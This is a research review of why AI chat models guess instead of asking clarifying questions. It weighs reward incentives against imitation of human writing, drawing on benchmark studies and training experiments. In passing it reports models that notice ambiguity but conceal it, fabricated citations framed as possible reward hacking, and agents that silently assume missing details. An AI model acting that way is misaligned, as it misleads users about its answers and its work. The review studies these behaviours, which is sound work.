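# Why AI models guess instead of asking: training incentives or habits copied from people

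## What is the reluctance to ask, and what could explain it?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that produce text a word or part of a word at a time. People often send these assistants requests that leave something out. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which doesn't specify the film. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film.

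An assistant can guess, which means picking a film and naming one actor as if there were no other. It can abstain, which means declining to answer, perhaps by saying "I don't know". Or it can ask a clarifying question, which requests information it needs to do what the user wants, such as "Do you mean the 1967 film or the 2016 one?" Naming both actors would also work here, but that approach works less well when the user wants a long report or a piece of software. The reluctance to ask is the habit language models have of mostly guessing. Some guess even on questions that they label unclear when asked to check.

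An underspecified request leaves out something needed to choose between reasonable readings. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for requests where the problem is clear but facts about the case are missing, as when a patient describes a symptom but not the rest of their history. It treats unclear intent separately. In both situations, a model can fill the gap with a guess instead of asking, and the user may not notice.

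In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research tool, which give some idea of what people leave out. They looked at cases where the researcher reworded a query after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 such cases, the final query contained information that the first one lacked, most often the scope of the question (a period, a place, a population) or the right technical term. All of these conversations needed a second try, so we can infer little from the figure about how common underspecified requests are in general.

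Asking is not always better than guessing, because answering a question takes the user's time. Suppose a wrong guess wastes ten minutes and answering a question takes half a minute. If the question would settle the matter, it is worth asking whenever the guess has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. Developers recognize this tradeoff. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should ask in cases of "genuine ambiguity". They also list asking more than necessary on simple tasks among the things that make Claude annoying. The puzzle is why models ask so little when a question would be worth the user's time.

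### How developers train a chat model

The main explanations point to different parts of a model's training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, none of which is marked as a good or bad reply. A model that has only been pretrained, called a base model, tends to continue a text rather than answer a person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produces George W. Bush, then carries on to the governor of Florida, then to John McCain and the rights of plant breeders.

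Post-training is everything after pretraining, and Lambert divides it into three methods. In one of them, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example replies. It also learns the basic form of a conversation, a request followed by a reply.

Preference training makes a model more likely to give the kinds of replies that raters prefer. The raters can be people or other models. They can't rate every possible reply, so developers usually use the ratings to train a separate model, called a reward model, that can score any reply. In the common version, if two replies get scores a and b, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The chat model then produces many replies, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

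The newest method in Lambert's list is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It works where a program can check the reply, as with maths problems or code, and this check replaces the reward model. The grading is often binary, so a correct answer earns 1 and everything else, including a question, earns 0.

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning teach by example, so the model learns to imitate existing text. Preference training and reinforcement learning teach by comparing or scoring responses. A habit of guessing could come from either kind of training.

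### How often models notice a gap, and how often they ask

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, measured both things on the same 1,000 questions. They drew the questions at random from AmbigQA, a dataset of short factual questions that annotators had labeled ambiguous or clear. The sample had 575 ambiguous questions and 425 clear ones. For example, the answer to "Who was the president?" depends on the year, and the answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on whether the user means the 1982, 1999 or 2014 version. AmbigQA also includes rewrites of the ambiguous questions, each spelling out one reading. The sample had 2,460 of these rewrites, or about 4.3 per ambiguous question.

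The researchers gave the questions to ten models: six from OpenAI, two Claude models from Anthropic and two Qwen models from Alibaba. One prompt told the model to answer the question. The other explained what makes a question ambiguous and told the model to judge whether this one was. The researchers ran both prompts with and without Wikipedia passages about the question. Another model, GPT-5 nano, then recorded whether each reply to the first prompt contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question.

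The table gives the results without the Wikipedia passages, in percent. The column for how often each model called clear questions ambiguous is 100 minus its accuracy on those questions.

| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | Asked about an ambiguous question | Asked about a clear question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
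| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Eight of the ten models labeled roughly 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous. When the prompt told them to answer, none asked a clarifying question in more than about 5% of replies, and seven did so for fewer than 1% of the ambiguous questions. For GPT-4o, this works out to about 460 questions judged ambiguous and about three clarifying questions. The models also very rarely refused to answer.

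The models asked even less often when they were given the Wikipedia passages. Claude Haiku's rate of asking on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude Sonnet's fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. In the judging setting, GPT-4o called 62% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous when it had the passages, down from 80% without them. This effect is strange because the passages don't settle which reading the user meant. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat the presence of supporting text as a sign that the question is answerable.

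The gap looks huge partly because some models call most questions ambiguous, even clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B gave that label to 69.7% of the ambiguous questions and 68.2% of the clear ones, so its labels barely distinguish the two. GPT-4o also gave it to 65% of the questions rewritten to remove the ambiguity. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet show a difference of about 20 points between ambiguous and clear questions, and these four are the best evidence that models can recognise ambiguity and still not ask. Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, though. Tang and colleagues found that AmbigQA's annotations were often incomplete or noisy, so they built a cleaner set of 100 questions, mostly drawn from it.

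Models rarely asked for clarification, and when they did, the question was not always ambiguous. Claude Haiku asked most often, but it asked slightly more about clear questions than about ambiguous ones. Qwen2.5-14B also asked more about clear questions. Claude Sonnet is the only model in the table that asked at a noticeable rate and mainly about ambiguous questions.

GPT-5 nano's labels are also inconsistent. It found an answer in 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions, a clarifying question in 0.3% and a refusal in none. At least 99.2% should therefore count as plain answers, but it gave that label to only 91.7%. Even if all the other replies contained a clarifying question, that would be only about 8% of replies, while GPT-4.1 classified 75.5% of the same questions as ambiguous. The inconsistency makes the size of the gap uncertain by several percentage points but doesn't eliminate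 it.

A bigger problem is that the test told models to answer, so a model that did may just have been following instructions. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) let models choose at each step whether to search a company's filings, put a yes-or-no question to a simulated user or give a final answer. Its 173 questions concern company accounts. For example, "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" has one answer for the whole company in 2023 ($46.75 billion) and another for the part that runs its apps ($62.87 billion). When they could ask, newer models such as GPT-5 did, and their questions usually concerned the right kind of ambiguity. They were much worse at using the replies. GPT-5 reached the intended answer 20.2% of the time when it had to do its own asking, and 95.4% when the researchers supplied the intended reading. Making it ask four times lowered the score to 1.5%.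 So how often a model asks depends heavily on whether the set-up presents asking as an option, and a model that asks more is not necessarily more useful.

The models in Su and Cardie's test also all date from 2025 or earlier, which is old by the standards of late 2026. It isn't certain which Claude models were tested, because the text refers to Claude 3.5 but one table lists the names of Claude 4.5 models. Newer systems still show the habit when the prompt doesn't suggest asking. Wen and colleagues removed key information from detailed research questions and gave them to three research agents (systems that search the web over many steps and write a report), one of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Most often the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Their reports covered less of what the original question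 called for, but the citations were about as accurate as before, so a user would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

### When a model does not see the gap

Sometimes a model guesses simply because it doesn't know that a question has another reading to ask about. This is a third explanation, alongside reward and imitation. For a question x, Tang and colleagues write W(x) for the set of all correct answers and M(x) for the correct answers that a particular model can produce. The snake question has two answers in W(x). If a model knows only the 2016 film, its M(x) contains only Scarlett Johansson, so it has no alternative to ask about. Under their rule, a model should abstain when M(x) is empty, answer when it contains one answer, and ask when it contains two or more.

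To find M(x), they gave each model the fully spelled-out versions of a question and recorded which of the correct answers it could reliably give. Larger models could give more, but even the strongest fell well short of the full set. Some of what looks like reluctance on AmbigQA is therefore probably lack of knowledge. The rule may overstate how much, because M(x) leaves out readings that a model can recognise but can't answer, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who knows there are two Jungle Book films but has forgotten both casts can still ask which one the user means.

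The judging test doesn't completely rule out inability either. Its prompt defines ambiguity and tells the model to look for it, so a model might find the second reading only because of the prompt and never notice it while answering. Wen and colleagues' study leaves the same doubt, because it judges whether an agent noticed a gap by what the agent wrote. An agent that noticed the gap but didn't mention it would be labeled as not noticing.

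In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) recorded the internal activity of three small models as they read questions, looking for a sign that the models detect ambiguity before they start to answer. A simple classifier could identify ambiguous questions from this activity with over 90% accuracy. Much of the signal came from just one to three neurons, the individual units of the network. When the researchers changed the activity of those neurons on AmbigQA questions that the models had answered directly, Llama 3.1 8B switched to declining or asking for clarification 52% of the time, Mistral 7B 18% and Gemma 7B 13%.

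If the signal is about ambiguity, these models had the information and didn't use it. But the clear questions were reworded versions of the ambiguous ones, with a date or a place added, so the classifier may partly have learned to detect extra detail. It labeled most of a separate set of trivia questions as clear, which is some evidence against this, but trivia questions also tend to be full of detail.

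Research on abstention suggests the same. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, used maths and code questions that have no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540°. In eleven models, a single direction in the internal activity separated possible from impossible questions well (0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), yet the models still answered impossible ones. That direction had almost nothing in common with the one that leads models to refuse harmful requests. Du and Hu conclude that the models detect the impossibility but that the signal isn't connected to the part that makes them decline. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes a similar gap in models that write out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning made them better at detecting missing information and at abstaining,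 but they still often detected the problem and answered anyway. None of this work tests clarifying questions directly, and models might abstain and ask for different reasons, but the results make it hard to believe that inability alone explains the reluctance to ask.

### Reward or imitation

In the remaining cases, the model guessed even though it had what it needed to see the gap. Su and Cardie attribute these guesses to reward. They say training favours replies that people rate as helpful, and models learn to hide their awareness of ambiguity when showing it doesn't earn a high reward. This is their interpretation of the result, and they don't test it. They didn't vary the reward or compare any model before and after preference training. A model that had learned from its pretraining text that factual questions get factual answers could have produced the same results.

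The incentive explanation, which is the general form of Su and Cardie's view, is that models guess because training and selection reward answers over questions. Binary grading gives full marks to a lucky guess and none to a question, and a rater who compares a finished answer with a question may well prefer the answer. Reinforcement learning then makes questions rarer. Developers who choose between versions of a model by benchmark score can add to the effect, because they will tend to drop a version that asks a lot. This can happen without anyone intending it, since Anthropic, for example, can want Claude to ask about genuine ambiguity and still train it with scores that favour guessing. If the incentive explanation is right, models should ask less as post-training goes on, and rewarding good questions should make them ask more again.

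According to the imitation explanation, models guess because they reproduce how people write, including people's reluctance to ask. This is plausible because pretraining is imitation and covers far more text than any later stage. Supervised fine-tuning could add to the effect if the people who write the example replies answer every prompt without asking for clarification. Imitation and training incentives can also overlap, since many of the raters in preference training are people with their own feelings about being asked questions. But "models copy people" could mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

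The most modest version is that models rarely ask because questions rarely appear at that point in the text they learned from. Encyclopedias, textbooks and news articles address readers who can't reply. On a forum, a person who finds a question unclear may move on without replying, while one who guesses leaves an answer for a model to learn from. This version doesn't require the model to have any attitude towards asking. It predicts that a model will ask more when the conversation resembles writing that is full of questions, such as a doctor's interview with a new patient.

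Another version is that models copy the confident tone of published writing. This could reduce asking indirectly, because a model writes its reply in order, and once it has begun with "The snake was voiced by", the natural next word is a name. But "Which film do you mean?" is also a confident sentence, and a model can hedge heavily while still guessing. Tone seems better at explaining why guesses sound so sure than why models don't ask.

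The most ambitious version is that models picked up a human motive for not asking along with human words. People protect their face, meaning their public image of competence and worth, and a person may stay quiet in a meeting because a question would reveal that they hadn't understood. On this version, something in the model now plays the role that fear of embarrassment plays in a person. Askell and Carlsmith come close to this idea. They consider what might happen if Claude took on "humanlike anxieties about self-continuity or failure", and they hope that it will be secure enough to "query user intent", but they don't measure whether Claude has such anxieties.

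The face version makes the boldest prediction, which is that a model should ask less when a question would make it look bad, such as when the prompt introduces it as a famous expert, and more when its reputation isn't at stake. The frequency version can also predict some of this, because experts in books and articles may ask fewer basic questions. An experiment to tell the two apart would have to change how embarrassing a question is while keeping the kind of conversation the same.

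## How would rewards and benchmarks teach a model to guess?

The most developed version of the incentive explanation is about hallucinations (confident false statements) rather than clarifying questions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares language models to students taking an exam where a blank earns nothing. Students who don't know the answer guess, because the guess might be right. Three of the four researchers work or worked at OpenAI, and they first made the argument in a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

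### Why guessing wins under binary grading

If a model's best guess has a chance p of being right, then under binary grading the guess scores p on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing therefore has the higher average score whenever p is above zero. When one of a finite number of plausible answers is correct, at least one of them must have a chance above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday. A guess of September 10 has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so on average it scores slightly more than "I don't know".

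A penalty for errors raises the confidence a model needs before guessing improves its expected score. If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for 3 points, and 90% for 9 points. Setting L to 0 gives binary grading again, where any chance of being right is enough.

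This fact about test scores also applies to models that can search the web, because a search can fail to find the answer. But it doesn't show that any real model guesses for this reason. That could happen only if tests used this kind of grading and the scores influenced how models turn out.

### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks that fed four well-known leaderboards in June 2025, and nine of them gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included multiple-choice science questions (GPQA), competition maths (MATH), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and a set of very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam).

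The exception was WildBench, where a model grades replies to real user chats from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign a 3 or 4 to replies that don't meaningfully help the user, and a 5 or 6 to "fair" replies that may contain hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a made-up answer. This conclusion comes from reading the instructions, not from grading replies.

The survey covered only ten benchmarks, which the researchers picked because they were influential. One of the leaderboards, HELM, draws on a collection of hundreds of tests, and "I don't know" is the correct answer in some of them. The survey is still informative about the scores developers were advertising in 2025.

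Kalai and colleagues say less about clarifying questions. They note that binary grading also gives no credit to answers that "request clarification", but their survey only records how benchmarks treat "I don't know". Their preprint also excludes ambiguous requests from its definition of an error. For example, if a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model talks about mobile phones, nothing in the prompt or the reply shows that the answer is wrong.

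A model may have reason to say "I don't know" to a hard question with one right answer, but it has no reason to ask what the question means. A model that asked only about unclear requests would therefore lose almost nothing on a benchmark made of clear ones. Such a benchmark can still discourage asking in two ways. First, a model that mistakes clear questions for unclear ones would lose points by asking about them. GPT-4.1 called about half of the clear questions in Su and Cardie's test ambiguous, and if it had asked about those, binary grading would have given it zero on each. Second, a model may learn from clear questions that it should always answer, and then do the same with unclear ones. Both are plausible, but neither follows from the scoring argument.

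### Asking compared with guessing

The same arithmetic can apply to asking questions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a request has two equally likely readings and the model answers correctly 90% of the time once it knows which one the user meant. An answer to the wrong reading always counts as wrong. Let c be the penalty for asking a question.

| Scoring rule | Guess | Ask, and the user replies | Ask, and nobody replies |
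|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a correct answer, 0 otherwise | 0.45 | 0.9 − c | 0 |
| 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one | −0.10 | 0.8 − c | 0 |

Under binary grading, the guess scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the user replies, asking scores higher as long as the penalty for the question, c, is below 0.45. In general, if the likelier reading has probability q and the model's accuracy on a known reading is a, asking scores higher when c is below a(1 − q). If one reading has a 95% chance of being right, the limit falls to 0.045, so a model should usually just answer.

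In most benchmarks, nobody answers the model's questions. If the model asks for clarification, its question is graded as its whole response and scores 0. Guessing is now the best move, although the request and the model are the same as before. A penalty for wrong answers makes guessing score worse than asking here, but asking still scores no better than "I don't know". Adding penalties to existing benchmarks could therefore produce models that abstain more but don't ask more.

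*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) introduces a training environment in which a shopping assistant has to work out which item a customer means. The assistant can ask up to three questions about things like brand, price or position, and a scripted customer answers them. A correct choice earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each question loses 0.1. An extra question therefore improves the expected score if it raises the chance of a correct choice by more than 5 percentage points. With this scoring, guessing in the illustration scores −0.1 and asking scores 0.7.

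### How scores could reach the model

Scores could shape a model through direct reward in training, through ratings of single replies, or through developers choosing the version that scores best.

Direct reward is the easiest to test. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, and varied the reward. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers. The table gives the results in percent, and the remaining replies were wrong.

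| Training | Llama 3.1 8B abstained | Llama 3.1 8B correct | Qwen2.5 7B abstained | Qwen2.5 7B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but told to abstain when unsure | 6.0 | 38.7 | 32.5 | 23.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers | 0.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 30.1 |
| Reward of 1 if correct, 0 otherwise | 0.0 | 56.3 | 0.0 | 37.0 |
| Reward of 1 if correct, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 53.6 | 34.9 | 83.0 | 11.9 |

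The binary reward eliminated abstention. The training method has the model try each question several times, then makes the attempts that scored above average more likely. Under a binary reward, an abstention never scores above average. If some attempt is correct, abstentions become less likely, and if none is correct, every attempt scores 0 and the model learns nothing from that question. With a penalty for errors, an abstention scores higher than a wrong answer, so the model learns to abstain on questions where every answer it tries is wrong. In this experiment, the models learned to abstain too much, and both gave fewer correct answers than before training.

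Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found the same effect in maths in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. After reinforcement learning on ordinary problems, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct declined 8% of unanswerable ones, down from 30%. When a tenth of the training problems were unanswerable and "I don't know" earned full marks on them, it declined 85%. Some of the unanswerable problems were ordinary ones with a key fact deleted, so they resemble underspecified requests. But the reward accepted only the words "I don't know", so a model that asked for the missing fact would have scored 0.

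Ratings work differently, because the benefit of a question comes later, when the user has replied and the model can give a better answer. A rater who sees only the question can't credit it for that later answer. Khebour and Krishnaswamy mention this as a possible reason why models ask less than people do. The effect could occur even if raters don't dislike questions, and any dislike would add to it.

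Kalai and colleagues argue most directly that benchmarks encourage guessing through developers' choices. They say that scores affect which data, architectures and algorithms developers choose throughout development. OpenAI writes in its summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but motivate developers to build models that guess.

Their main example uses SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The newer GPT-5 mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but with a one-point penalty for errors, it would average −0.56 and GPT-5 mini −0.05. They also tested a safeguard that makes a model abstain when two of its own attempts disagree. It reduced errors in all four models they tried, but it also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so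 a developer who looked only at accuracy would have a reason to leave the safeguard out.

These results show how scoring rules rank models, but not whether developers act on the rankings, and Kalai and colleagues didn't train any model under different rewards. Their own example suggests that developers don't always follow an accuracy ranking, since OpenAI released GPT-5 mini despite its lower accuracy on this test. The model may have scored better on other tests.

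### What the incentive explanation predicts

If rewards taught models not to ask, the reluctance should appear or grow during post-training. Direct reward should have this effect during reinforcement learning, and ratings should have it during preference training. Selection isn't tied to a particular stage, but if it contributes, the versions that developers keep should ask less often than the ones they drop.

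If a model learns from rewards, how often it asks should also depend on the scoring rule. Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out that when a model instead learns by copying an ideal questioner, an unnecessary question and a wrong answer count as equally bad mismatches. Changing the penalty for asking therefore doesn't change what the model learns unless somebody also changes the examples.

There is strong evidence that this prediction holds for abstention. The two studies above support it, as does *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), which gave expressions of uncertainty the same reward as correct answers. Qwen3-8B had rarely abstained before this training, but afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one factual test.

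There is also some direct evidence that training affects how much a model asks. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) compares models trained with patient and impatient simulated users. Both models then interacted with a patient user, once with a fixed number of questions and once choosing how many to ask. When they could choose, the model trained with patient users got answers to 1.9 fewer questions than when the number was fixed, and the model trained with impatient users got answers to 4.8 fewer. The effect of training with impatient users carried over to a user who would have kept answering.

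A third prediction is that the reluctance should extend to tools. If rewards cause it, a model should be as reluctant to query a database as to ask a person when both lower its score equally and provide equally useful information. In a training task with a search tool and no user, a search can raise the score and a question can't, so a model could learn to search a lot and never ask. It would then seem reluctant to ask people in particular, but rewards alone would explain this. A fair test therefore has to offer the same information from the person and the tool, with the same penalty for using either.

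### Does an incentive show that training instilled the habit?

The weak point in the argument is the step from showing that guessing is rewarded to concluding that models guess because it is rewarded. In Gao and colleagues' table, supervised fine-tuning on correct answers removed abstention just as completely as the binary reward did. If a finished model never abstains, we therefore can't tell from that alone which kind of training was responsible.

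*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) put 900 questions to twelve open models at different stages of training. The rate of invented references rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Most of the rise came during supervised fine-tuning, after which the odds of fabrication were about 10 times the base model's. They reached about 17 times after preference training and did not rise further in the last stage. Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward, so reward can't directly explain the early rise. Reward could still explain it indirectly if the example replies came from models already trained with reward.

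Before collecting the data, Naboulsi also predicted that fabrication would rise most for real but obscure works, where a model has the most to gain by inventing something. The data did not support this prediction. Naboulsi concludes that reward is a possible but unproven cause, and that proving it is a cause requires changing the reward during training.

Gao et al. and Shi et al. made that change for abstention, so we know that a binary reward can remove it. We don't know whether this happened in commercial models, which are much larger and go through many kinds of training.

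*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive account altogether, arguing that hallucination comes from the structure of the models and persists in base models when the incentives are gone. Kalai and colleagues agree that pretraining alone produces errors, and they prove a theorem about it. But why a model lacks the right answer is a separate question from what it does when it lacks one. Changing the reward raised Llama's abstention rate from 0% to 53.6% without changing the model's structure, so structure can't be the only reason models answer when they should abstain.

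Clarifying questions pose a further problem because reward can only work on behavior that a model already shows. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tested Qwen2.5 7B on questions about financial tables. The model never asked for clarification, either when told to answer directly or after supervised fine-tuning. They then used reinforcement learning with a bonus of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and a penalty of 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous question or for asking about a clear one. After this training, the model asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous questions and 26.0% of the clear ones.

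This confirms that rewards can teach a model to ask, but not that earlier rewards had taught it not to. Li and colleagues note that a reward for useful questions gives no signal when none of the model's attempts contains a question. If a model almost never asks after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, later rewards have few questions to suppress, and even a reward that favors questions may have none to reinforce. The model would keep guessing under either kind of reward, and the habit would have come from the text it learned to imitate.

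## Do people avoid asking to save face, and could a model learn it from text?

The theory that models guess because they imitate people saving face holds only if people avoid asking for fear of looking bad, and if enough of that fear shows in their writing for a model to learn it.

### What people risk by asking

Goffman's 1955 essay, reprinted in *Interaction Ritual* (1967), made face a concept in social science. According to Psych Safety's *On Face-Work*, a short guide to the essay, face is the positive social value that people claim through the role others think they are playing. It belongs to the encounter rather than the person, so someone can have it in one meeting and lose it in the next. In their 1987 book on politeness, the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson split face into the wish to be approved of and the wish not to be imposed on. A question can threaten both, because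 it may make the asker look less able and it takes up the other person's time.

In 1983 Susan Ashford and Larry Cummings applied the idea to the workplace, proposing that people seek feedback less when asking would damage the image they want others to have of them. Vernon Miller and Fredric Jablin, writing about new employees in 1991, added that people who fear this damage still look for the information, but often by hinting, watching colleagues or asking someone else.

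Brooks, Gino and Schweitzer (2015), in *Smart People Ask for (My) Advice*, found that people held back from asking for advice because they worried about appearing incompetent. This fear was usually mistaken, since others rated those who asked as more competent than those who didn't. In one experiment, described in Florida Tech's *Seek Advice!*, 170 people worked on a brainteaser and exchanged messages with an anonymous partner, who either asked for advice or just said "I hope it went well". Those asked for advice rated the partner as more competent. Scientific American's *Asking Advice Makes a Good Impression* attributes this to flattery, because being asked makes advisers feel clever and they think better of the person who recognized it.

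MIT Sloan Management Review's *Does Deciding to Seek Advice Signal Weakness?* reports that the effect held especially for difficult problems, and Government Executive (2015) reports that it reversed when the person being asked knew nothing about the topic. An independent replication would also be useful, because Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding misconduct in other papers of hers. She denies the misconduct.

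Whether the fear is justified matters little for what a model learns, because people decide what to write and what to hold back based on what they expect others to think. The fear may also be easy for others to miss. Bohns and Flynn (2010) found in *Why didn't you just ask?* that people who could help underestimate how uncomfortable it is to ask.

But asking for advice and asking for clarification don't carry the same risk. Someone who asks for advice admits not knowing something that others might expect them to know. An assistant that asks which Jungle Book film the user means admits only to not knowing what the user had in mind, which the user nearly always knows. If anyone loses face, it may be the user, since the question implies that the request was unclear. Much depends on the wording, because, as *On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity* points out, ways of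 asking a speaker to clarify differ in who they imply is responsible for the problem. A model that copied human tact could therefore avoid asking in order to spare the user embarrassment, without anything like a fear for its own image.

### How often people ask in conversation

People often ask each other to explain themselves, so fear of looking foolish does not govern all talk. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, filmed informal conversations in 12 languages, including English, Mandarin, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours, they counted 2,053 occasions when a listener signalled a problem with what someone had just said and left the speaker to fix it, or about one every 1.4 minutes.

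The requests took the same three forms in every language. A listener could say something like "Huh?", ask about one part ("Who?") or offer a guess for the speaker to confirm ("She had a boy?"). People tended to choose the most specific form they could, even though "Huh?" takes less effort and leaves most of the work to the speaker. The request and the fix together were usually about as long as the original remark, so asking took very little time.

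These were conversations between friends and relatives, who have less reason to worry about their image than a new employee talking to a manager. Many of the requests also dealt with noise or distraction, and asking someone to repeat a sentence you didn't hear doesn't reveal ignorance. So the count doesn't refute the research on face at work. It does rule out a general human reluctance to ask, and a model that copied the way people talk to their families would ask very often.

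### What reaches the page

Very little of this talk ends up in writing. Novelists leave most of the "Huh?"s out of dialogue, and news articles give the result of an interview without the reporter's follow-up questions. But some kinds of text are full of questions.

Goddard and Gillespie (2025), in *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, looked for requests for clarification in 157,667 posts and comments from 25 communities on Reddit, a discussion site. They labeled some discussions by hand and trained a small language model to label the rest. The model marked 16.65% of the posts and comments as requests for clarification, and 58.48% of the discussions contained at least one. The rate ranged from about 7% in one community to 34% in another, where users interview well-known people.

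The definition of a clarifying question was broad. In one example, somebody asks how "potential difference" works and gets the reply "Gravitational? Electrical?" That is a clarifying question in the strict sense, because the answer depends on which one the person means. In another, a user says they can't post a video and somebody replies "But why can't you?", which challenges an answer rather than working out what a request meant. The high rate in the interview community suggests that ordinary interview questions counted too. The share of strict clarifying questions must be lower than 16.65%, though it isn't clear by how much. Reddit is also only one kind of writing, so an estimate for all of a model's training text would need counts for books, news and code as well, weighted by how much of each the developer uses.

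Nearly half of the requests on Reddit (44.80%) got no reply, and over half of those were posted directly under the original post. Next-word prediction doesn't penalise a question for going unanswered, so training on these requests wouldn't make a model ask less. But the text has fewer examples of somebody asking, getting an answer and then giving better help. This could be one reason why GPT-5 was much better at asking than at using the replies in Wang and colleagues' test on company accounts.

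Silence also leaves no record, which can make asking look more common than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 readers find a forum question unclear. Eighty move on, fifteen guess and five ask what the writer meant. The page omits the 80 who moved on, so a quarter of the visible replies are questions even though only 5% of the readers asked. Their absence can explain why a model rarely writes "I don't know" better than it can explain why a model rarely asks.

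Writing also loses the context that made a question clear. Suppose two friends have just seen the 2016 Jungle Book film, and one messages the other to ask who voiced the snake. The other correctly replies "Scarlett Johansson" without needing to ask which film, but the messages don't mention that they saw it. A model trained on these messages would learn to answer such questions directly without knowing what the friend knew, so it would guess even though the people it copied did not.

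### How rare questions in text become rare questions in output

In pretraining, the model gives a probability to every next word, and each training step raises the probability of the word that came next in the text. Over many similar passages, the probabilities move towards the frequencies in the text. If 2% of unclear questions in a certain kind of text lead to a clarifying question, a model that has learned this well will give a clarifying question a probability of about 2% in that context.

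The table shows how this could work. All the numbers are invented.

| Kind of text | Unclear questions | Followed by a clarifying question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quizzes and reference pages | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% |
| Forums | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| Interviews by doctors and advisers | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All text | 10,000 | 159 | 1.6% |

A model that reproduced these frequencies would ask 1.6% of the time overall, but the rate would vary a lot with the prompt because the model matches the kind of text it seems to be continuing. A short factual question looks like part of a quiz, so the model would ask about one time in a thousand. It would ask more often than not after a patient's account of a new pain, which looks like the start of an interview. The calculation makes no assumption about embarrassment or any other motive.

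The way developers run a model can make rare replies even rarer. They often use a setting that favors likelier words. At one common strength, it squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If we treat the choice between answering and asking as a single step, a 10% chance of asking falls to 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.9²), or about 1.2%, while a 60% chance rises to about 69%. If the model always takes the likeliest option, it never asks in the 10% case. The setting amplifies whichever reply the text made more common, whether that is a question or an answer.

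This simple account has a weakness as an explanation of finished assistants. Developers also train a model on conversations between a user and an assistant, which could move it towards any row of the table. If it ends up near the top row, we still need to explain why it behaves like a reference page rather than an adviser.

### Could a model learn the motive as well?

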